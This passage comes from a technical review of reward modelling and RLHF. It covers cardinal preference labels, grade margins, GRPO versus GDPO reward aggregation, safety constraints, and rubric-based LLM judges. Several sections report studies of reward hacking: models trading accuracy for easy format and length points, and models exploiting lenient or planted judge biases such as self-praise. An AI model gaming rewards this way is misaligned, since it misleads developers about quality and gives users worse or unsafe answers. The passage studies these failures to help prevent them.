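In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. CDPO learned from the exact difference between the reward model's scores for two answers, while DPO learned only which score was higher. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that CDPO's gain in reward over the base model was about 50% larger than DPO's. The two methods ranked pairs with small score differences about equally well, but CDPO did better on pairs with large differences.

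CDPO also earned more reward after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that recording how much better an answer is would be worthwhile even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many labels. Their comparison supports this for a seventh as many labels, not a tenth, and only if the recorded amounts contain no errors. The labels came from the same kind of scoring that later judged the answers, and human raters are much less precise than that.

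The third experiment used the real amounts from CardinalPrefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the preferred answer was better mainly in substance (including accuracy, completeness and reasoning) or in style. All figures are percentages.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the pair as the rater did | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by the amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
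| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3 | 33.7 |

CDPO did not get more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs raters cared about most, and it did better on substance and worse on style. This pattern matches the theory's prediction. However, guessing would score 50% on the first four tests, and both methods scored barely above that overall and below it on substance.

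Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error or the number of pairs in each group. The style figures match 6 and 5 correct rankings out of 9, so that group may have been tiny. The results also depend heavily on the penalty β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, while at 0.25 both scored 34.0%. CDPO was ahead on the amount-weighted measure at all three settings, which is somewhat reassuring. But a gain of 2.4 points on substance is weak evidence when changing β can move the results this much.

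Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring factual accuracy. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and it shows almost no difference. None of the experiments tested safety directly. The evidence suggests that prices can redirect training towards what raters value, but not yet that they make a model more truthful or safer.

Raters also named these amounts without having to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar. Exaggeration would distort the labels only if raters inflated some amounts more than others, for example by claiming they would pay a lot for safety because that sounds responsible. If they inflated every amount by the same factor, rescaling would remove the exaggeration.

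Like win-or-lose labels, these prices leave out the benefit to the people a refusal protects. To count it, a developer would have to ask what the refusal is worth to everyone it affects.

### Grades and preference margins

Grades are a cheaper way to record strength, and Meta used them to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, the company subtracted a margin m from the score difference in the usual loss:

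loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

One version set the margin m at 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". To reach the same loss, the reward model then has to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when one is significantly better than when it is slightly better. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and larger margins improved accuracy on them further. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes.

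Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Meta still collected grades, but according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and treated those two grades the same.

Meta's decision suggests that a margin adds little to a reward model's accuracy once there is plenty of data. It is weaker evidence about rare, dangerous errors, which margins are not well suited to fixing. The table compares the margin with two other ways of using grades, showing how hard one label pushes the scores apart when the reward model scores both answers equally.

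| Loss | Use of the grade | Push from the top grade | Push from the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ignores it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | Subtracts 3 or 0 from the score difference | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | Multiplies the loss by 3 or 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft label | Treats it as a 95% or 65% chance of winning | 0.45 | 0.15 |

With these settings, a top-grade label counts at most three times as much as a lowest-grade one. If the dose correction gets the top grade and thirty formatting improvements get the lowest, the formatting labels still count at least ten times as much in total. A developer could multiply the loss for the top grade by 500 instead of 3, but would have to choose that number because the grade doesn't determine it.

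*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scaled loss and compared it with the standard and margin losses on the same data. The paper tested reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The standard and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The scaled loss raised the safety score from 90.5 to 93.2 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0.

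These gains hardly carried over to language models trained directly on the graded pairs. Models trained with DPO versions of the standard, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard. Reinforcement learning with the researchers' best reward model reached 85.0, so the training method mattered far more than the use of grades. All these tests count every prompt or pair equally within a category, so they could miss an improvement on a few very high-stakes prompts.

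### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

The numbers in the table above are choices that developers made by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the data instead. Their model divides the possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and training adjusts the boundaries along with the scores. If d is the score difference and ζ is the upper boundary of a grade, then:

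P(this grade or a lower one) = σ(ζ − d)

Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers everything above 3. For a pair with a difference of 2, the model assigns a probability of 35% to "better", 27% to "much better" and 20% to "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other answer.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2's graded preferences. The model misranked 282 of RewardBench's nearly 3,000 pairs, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model trained without the grades. In the pairs it misranked, it scored the worse answer 0.50 higher on average, compared with 3.83 for the standard model. Smaller errors are safer in reinforcement learning because exploiting them raises a language model's reward by less.

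The drop in the size of errors is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by five would make the errors five times smaller without changing any rankings. Unlike the standard loss, the new method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and therefore the scores, from growing. Some of the drop may come from these smaller scores rather than better judgement. The number of errors isn't affected by the scale.

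It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the grades themselves. The new method had a higher RewardBench average than the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in only three of six combinations of dataset and base model. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade. The average score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They see this as a sign that the method handles noise well. The result also suggests that, on this benchmark, the exact grade matters much less than which answer won, because moving a label by one grade never turns a win into a loss.

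Even with learned boundaries, the distances between grades don't correspond to fixed differences in value. In the example above, "much better" begins at 3 and "slightly better" at 0.5. These numbers reflect how predictably raters use the words, so the first improvement isn't necessarily worth six times as much as the second. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a rater could reasonably choose "much better" both for correcting a dangerous dose, worth 100 units, and for cutting an irrelevant paragraph, worth 5. And because raters may judge each pair by the standards of its own prompt, one limerick can be "much better" than another even when the improvement matters little.

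Liu and colleagues suggest giving grades a numerical meaning by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate than those trained on win-or-lose labels. This definition fixes the vague wording, but it measures how widely people agree that an answer is better, so an answer can get a high grade for a small advantage that nearly everyone agrees on, such as having no spelling mistakes.

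### Marking answers separately

Raters can also score each answer separately, and the developer can subtract one score from the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as a direct comparison. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 7, and another group compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of the comparisons. In some of these cases, only one method produced a tie. The answers tended to seem closer in quality when the results differed than when they matched.

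The format also changed which qualities raters rewarded. Crowdworkers gave higher marks to denser answers when marking them separately, but preferred accuracy when they compared two answers directly. A rater who sees two different figures side by side may ask which is right, but may not notice a single wrong figure. If so, replacing comparisons with separate marks could make accuracy count for less, even though marks look more informative. One advantage of asking for a price is that raters still see the answers side by side.

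The choice of format can also affect the evaluation of a finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on marks and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select answers. When people compared the answers directly, the system trained on comparisons beat the base model's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on marks beat it by 5.3. When people gave marks instead, the system trained on comparisons led by 4 points and the one trained on marks by 5.

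HelpSteer2-Preference found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between graded preferences and differences in marks. But its raters marked both answers just before comparing them, and Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements. Before this filtering, the raters' agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. The marks also didn't capture small differences, as raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time when both had the same mark for helpfulness.

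### Do raters have a stable strength of preference?

All of these methods assume that raters know how strongly they prefer an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no settled preference and make one up when asked. One participant in PRISM saw the same exchange three times, with the user writing "Hello" and the model offering to help, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person saw two differently worded requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and rated one 100 for harm and the other 0. If raters chose prices this way, a squared loss would treat passing impressions as large differences in value.

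Such extreme cases were a minority. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% scored them more than 30 points apart. Three pairs are too few to show how common the problem is elsewhere.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a topic, compared with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

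This could matter a lot for safety, since it suggests that unstable judgements make labels more permissive. But the measure of consistency is doubtful. A careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones will look inconsistent because their ratings within that topic vary, while someone who rates all of them near 100 will look both consistent and strict. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five raters. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Since using only one half of the raters changed some verdicts whichever half was kept, part of the effect probably comes from prompts on which opinion is almost evenly split.

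The data are ratings of single prompts and answers, not prices or pairwise choices. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their objection applies to win-or-lose labels too, because a rater with no preference still has to pick a winner, but it is more serious for prices. A rater might pay $5 for a correction on Monday and $15 on Friday, yet pick the same winner both times.

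That noise matters less when the stakes vary widely. If correcting a dangerous dose is worth 500 times as much as improving a heading, a threefold error hardly affects the comparison, but the same error would hide the difference between two headings. Averaging many prices would also reduce random noise.

To check whether a rater's judgments are stable, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, which adds about 5% to the cost in their worked example. Whitfill and Slocum measured how well different raters agreed, but did not report whether the same rater would give the same price twice. That would be useful to know before anyone collects prices on a large scale.

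### Errors that only some raters notice

Asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer can help if even a few of them notice an error, such as the wrong paracetamol dose in the polished answer. No scale can recover an error that every rater misses. Suppose 10% of raters spot the wrong dose and would pay $100 for the correct answer, while the other 90% would pay $3 for the polished one. The polished answer wins nine comparisons out of ten, and collecting more win-or-lose labels would not change that. But a squared loss fits the average amount, which is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 3 = $7.30 in favour of the correct answer. With these amounts, the correct answer comes out ahead once about 3% of raters notice the error.

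A mistaken rater has just as much influence as a correct one, so a developer who collects prices has good reason to have a pharmacist check the pairs with the highest prices first.

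## What is lost when separate scores are added into one reward?

Developers can score accuracy, safety and style separately instead of merging them into a single label. A fact check could then mark the paracetamol answer down for its 6 grams, however well it scored for its friendly opening and neat timetable. But reinforcement learning needs one number per answer to determine whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Developers usually add the scores to get this number, and a quality can lose weight in the total even if every score is correct.

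### How two rewards can count for no more than one

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, converts each answer's total score into a signal called the advantage:

advantage = (total − mean total of the group) / standard deviation of the group's totals

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for following the required format. The first answer earns neither point and the second earns only the format point, so the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting their mean, 0.5, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.71, gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. On another prompt, the first answer again earns neither point, but the second earns both. The totals are now 0 and 2, but the standard deviation has also doubled,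 so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, and the answer that earns both points gets the same advantage as the one that earned only the format point.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA identified this problem and proposed a fix in *GDPO* (2026). Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. When the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the answers, so the advantages are ±0.71. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the first signal twice as strong as the second.

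| What the two answers earn | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward; one reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither reward; both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Only correctness; only format | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO's gains in practice were modest. In a test of whether models call outside software correctly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and its average rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. On four sets of coding problems, training with two rewards under GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the programs from GDPO-trained models had fewer bugs.

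A simpler fix would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5 for the first row of the table and ±1 for the second. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model never learned the required format and was slightly less accurate than with ordinary GRPO.

### Easy rewards and hard ones

A model can often learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows how one of them, DeepSeek-R1-7B, performed after this training on AIME, a difficult school competition.

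| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the two rewards were simply added, both methods made the model less accurate on AIME than it had been before training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and they clearly did so more often only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better, because a short wrong answer then earned nothing. AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. On some easier tests, GRPO was slightly ahead of GDPO.

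Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length, so a short, correctly formatted wrong answer earned two points out of three. Within five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. By the end, average accuracy on three tests had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%, and correct formatting had risen from 25.6% to 94.4%. Each reward measured what it was supposed to, so *Multi-Reward Hacking (2026)* treats such failures as a property of the combined reward rather than of any one score. But the same equal weights raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%, so the damage isn't inevitable.

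As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. This brought Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 60.7%, but its formatting score was 70.2%, well below the 94.4% from fixed weights. The plain average of accuracy, format and length was also lower than with fixed weights (66.8 against 75.4). The result is an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two, which most people would accept for mathematics. But the rule sets weights by training progress rather than importance, so by default it would also raise the weight of a trivial quality that was hard for the model to learn.

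*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on reinforcement learning, provides some further support for making minor rewards depend on correctness. None of its four attempts at GDPO-style training beat a baseline that did this. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

### What equal weights mean

Scores often come on different scales. Suppose a fact checker gives accurate answers 1 and inaccurate answers 0, while a style model scores answers from 0 to 10. An accurate answer with a style score of 4 gets a total of 5, and an inaccurate answer with a style score of 6 gets a total of 6. GRPO therefore makes the inaccurate answer more likely, even though the developer gave both scores a weight of 1.

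Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the weight that each score really has in GRPO:

effective weight = chosen weight × standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the total

In this example, the effective weight of accuracy is 1 and that of style is 2. The score with the wider spread dominates the sum. Under the same formula, a chosen weight can also have no effect. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, only the style scores vary, and the total varies exactly as much as the weighted style score, so the effective weight of style is 1 whether the developer chose 1 or 0.01. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each score, so a weight of 0.01 stays small.

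GDPO would also stop B from winning, but it would not make A win. A is ahead on accuracy by +0.71 and behind on style by −0.71, so both answers have zero advantage and neither becomes more likely. With yes-or-no rewards, GRPO also gives both answers zero advantage, as the last row of the first table shows. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages also cancel exactly in an example from Liu and colleagues, where the first two of three answers earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward taken separately. To favour the accurate answer, someone has to give accuracy the larger weight.

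Normalising can also discard information a developer needs about how much raters value each quality. Suppose raters price each quality, as in Whitfill and Slocum's method, at 100 for the correct dose and 0.2 for better formatting. In a plain sum, a correct but untidy answer beats a neat but dangerous one by 99.8. In a group of two, GDPO reduces both gaps to ±0.71, so the answers tie. GRPO ranks this pair correctly, but it also gives ±0.71 to a pair that differs only in formatting, so the higher stakes of the medical question are lost.

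In larger groups, equal weights under GDPO mean that one standard deviation of accuracy counts as much as one standard deviation of style, measured across the model's sampled answers to the same prompt. That is a sensible default when the scales are arbitrary. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, used GDPO at Apple to train models that describe images, with separate scores for correctness, coverage and fluency. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same total, even if their separate scores differ, whereas GDPO generally can. But the trade-off GDPO makes between qualities may not be the one a developer would choose.

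### Setting the conflicts aside

Several later methods try to avoid adding up scores that disagree. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops answers that score above the group's average on one reward and below it on another, or only those where the disagreement is severe. This stops opposing signals from cancelling, but it can discard correct answers that are badly formatted. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a tool-calling task, 23–27% of the answers dropped by the stricter version of this filter contained exactly the right tool calls.

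Xu and colleagues recover some of these answers by looking for pairs in which one answer is at least as good as the other on every reward and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. They then supplement the usual training signal with a loss, similar to DPO's, that makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on API-Bank, a test of 597 tool-calling questions, after training with rewards for correctness and length.

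| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| GDPO | 61.0 | 65.5 |
| GD2PO | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| GPDPO | 65.0 | 66.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the lead over GDPO on the larger model is three questions. The results for the smaller model are more convincing, partly because of a control. When the researchers instead chose the better answer in each pair by its total score, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. So the improvement came from using pairs without a conflict, not just from having extra pairs.

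However, dominance can't guide developers in the cases where they most need guidance. If one answer is plain but gives the right dose, and another is polished but gives the wrong one, neither dominates, so the new loss skips the pair. Such conflicts can be common. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 93,000 pairs of summaries and found that in 60% of them the summary people judged better was also longer, and so lost on concision. Their method keeps these pairs and adjusts the direction of each training step to help both qualities where possible, but the developer must still choose how much weight each quality gets. With 80% of the weight on quality, the method improved both quality and concision on held-out pairs, whereas two simpler methods generally improved quality at the expense of concision.

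### Mixing models instead of rewards

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each reward, plus one that learns to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards. All of these policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose each word, the system takes an adjustable weighted sum of the scores that the reward-specific policies give each possible next word, then subtracts a small fraction of the failing policy's score.

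The method did particularly well at satisfying several rewards at once. After training with it, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave answers that were both correct and properly formatted on 28.4% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 8.7% after GDPO. Most of that gain came from formatting, which rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose only from 28.4% to 33.0%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the joint figure was 28.6% compared with 26.8%, and accuracy was still 2 points lower than before training. The method also slightly improved scores for both usefulness and harmlessness on all three sets of prompts tested.

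Separate policies don't remove the need for weights. In the ideal case, the best policies for two rewards, r₁ and r₂, multiply the base policy by e^(r₁/β) and e^(r₂/β). Combining them with weights a₁ and a₂ that sum to 1 gives:

base policy × e^((a₁ × r₁ + a₂ × r₂)/β)

This is also the best policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards. The benefit is that the rewards don't interfere with each other during training, and the developer can change the weights afterwards without retraining. It takes more computation, since the system has to run every policy for every word.

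### Putting a limit on harm

A developer can set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it, rather than decide how much helpfulness would make up for an unsafe answer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to language models. Raters compared each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, R, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, C.

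The safe and unsafe marks are essential, because comparisons alone don't fix a zero point from which to measure a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore train the cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The aim is then:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To apply the limit, training uses a multiplier, λ, which can't be negative:

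objective = average R − λ × (average C + d)

Training alternates between improving the model on this objective and updating λ. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, so harm lowers the objective more. If the average cost is under the limit, λ falls towards zero. If a change to the model would add 1 to average helpfulness and 0.6 to average cost, it lowers the objective by 0.2 when λ is 2, so training discourages it. When λ is 1, the same change raises the objective by 0.4.

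Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards. More recently, Girgis and colleagues combined constraints with GRPO and normalised each score separately, as GDPO does. On school mathematics problems, they made brevity the main reward and set minimum rates for correct answers, proper formatting and whole-number answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% of the problems right, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long (257 tokens against 127). The accuracy gains over GDPO were smaller for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, at 8.3 and 3.2 points. GDPO might have closed some of the gap with a larger weight on correctness, but the developer would have had to find that weight by trial and error.

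A limit on the average cost can hide rare, severe errors. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe. If 999 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about −0.5, which passes when d is 0. Girgis and colleagues count violations instead, so safe answers can't make up for a dangerous one, but a fatal dose then counts the same as a trivial breach. An average measured on a sample can also look safe by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore train against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit and then give the finished model a separate statistical safety test.

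Giving a total reward of zero to any answer that breaks a rule can hinder training when violations are common, because if every attempt scores zero, the rewards don't show which was closest to being acceptable. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues found that such a reward lowered a model's overall score from 0.65 to 0.61, while constraints raised it to 0.77. The conditional length reward in the mathematics experiments didn't have this problem, because correct answers always earned their own reward.

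### Sums, limits and strict priority

A third option is strict priority, which mathematicians call lexicographic order. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) defines it, even a tiny gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second, so the second matters only when there is a tie on the first. Suppose a developer can choose among four versions of a medical assistant:

| Version | Dangerous answers per 1,000 | Helpfulness, out of 100 |
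|---|---|---|
| A, which refuses all questions about doses | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 70 |
| C | 3 | 80 |
| D | 20 | 90 |

A sum subtracts a fixed number of helpfulness points for each dangerous answer per 1,000. If that number is 0.5, D wins with 80 points. At 1, C wins with 77, and at 6, B wins with 64. A wins only if the number is above 50. If the developer instead sets a limit of 5 dangerous answers per 1,000, C wins, and with a limit of 2, B wins. Strict priority for safety always selects A, giving up 50 points of helpfulness to prevent one dangerous answer in 1,000.

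In this example, a limit of 5 and a penalty of 1 select the same version, but they can select different versions when circumstances change. If users start asking harder questions and every version's rate of dangerous answers doubles, the sum still selects C, which now gives 6 dangerous answers per 1,000, while the limit selects B. The limit works less well when safety is easy to improve, because it doesn't reward going below 5. At the original rates, it would favor a version with 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 and a helpfulness of 80.1 over C, which gives only 3.

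Strict priority is also hard to apply. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness, explains that developers can't fully optimise a language model for the first objective before starting on the second. It approximates the rule by building preference pairs that reflect the order and training on them with methods such as DPO. Measured harm rates are almost never exactly equal, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

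The developer therefore has to make a value judgement under every rule, by setting a penalty for each dangerous answer, a limit on their number, or an order of priorities with a margin for ties. A limit is probably the easiest to discuss with outsiders. A pharmacist can say whether 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 is acceptable, but would struggle to say whether the penalty should be 1 or 6. The weight raters give to dangerous answers could help to set the penalty, but it mostly reflects the harm they notice.

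Even a well-chosen limit or penalty helps little if the safety score is wrong. If an automatic checker misses half of the dangerous answers, C appears to give 1.5 per 1,000 when it actually gives 3, so it passes a limit of 2. A penalty of 6, which would select B if the counts were accurate, also selects C.

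## Do rubrics and fact checks protect neglected qualities?

A limit on dangerous answers works only if something detects the danger. A developer can use an LLM judge to check every answer against a rubric, or compare the answer's claims with outside sources and reward the model for getting them right.

### From a checklist to a reward

The judge decides whether each criterion is true of the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as:

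reward = (sum of w × g for positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) for negative criteria) / sum of all |w|

An invented rubric for the paracetamol question shows how this works. Answer A is the single correct sentence, and answer B is the polished timetable with the wrong limit.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours | 5 | Yes | No |
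| Says how long to wait between doses | 2 | No | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol | 2 | No | No |
| Sets out the doses clearly | 1 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −5 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 3/15 = 0.20 |

The rater in the original example preferred B, but A scores much higher on the rubric. The rubric's writer needs to look up the right limit only once, and the judge can then check every answer against it. The weights also show that the limit matters five times as much as the layout, which a win-or-lose label can't show. Rubrics could therefore correct for the rater's inattention and supply the information about importance that the label lacks, if the judge applies the criteria properly and the list covers what matters.

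### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the first condition by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public dataset of criteria written by language models. In each subject, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

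Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit on 300 test questions. The table shows the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

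With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without giving correspondingly better answers. Weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied statements as explicit, and accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. The last mistake especially harms accuracy, because a judge that accepts any mention of a daily limit will also accept a wrong one, such as 6 grams.

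Training with the weak judge still raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. The score then fell to 0.277 by step 450, compared with 0.316 for the model trained with the strong judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between judges' scores when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. In their science run, a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion was always rewarded, reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

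Judges can also reward things that aren't in the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the reward. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found a particular irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout, and the model's praise for its own answer. The researchers tested each on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

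Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When training included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The model took about 460 steps to start exploiting this bonus, compared with 68 for a bonus for blessings, so a developer who checked the self-praise run after 300 steps would probably have seen nothing wrong. Features that tended to occur in good answers early in training generally spread sooner. An obvious bonus of this size is probably easier to exploit than most natural biases, so the experiment shows how a hidden preference can take over but doesn't measure how often this happens.

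### Better scores and worse answers

The medical run with the strong judge produced the finding most relevant to neglected qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

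The judges working without the rubric also rated each quality from 1 to 7. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
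| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The factual correctness rating may have fallen because the answers got longer, rather than because a larger share of their claims were false. The rating depended on the number of errors, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a given question, answers that covered more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Even so, the extra true claims do little to help a patient who acts on a false one.

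The overall preference for the untrained model also depends on the judges' instructions, which told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own trained models beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under these instructions and in 88.6% under instructions from another study. The drop in concision is too large to dismiss, but weighing it against the gain in completeness is a value judgement, and no patients or doctors took part in these comparisons.

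### What the rubrics left out

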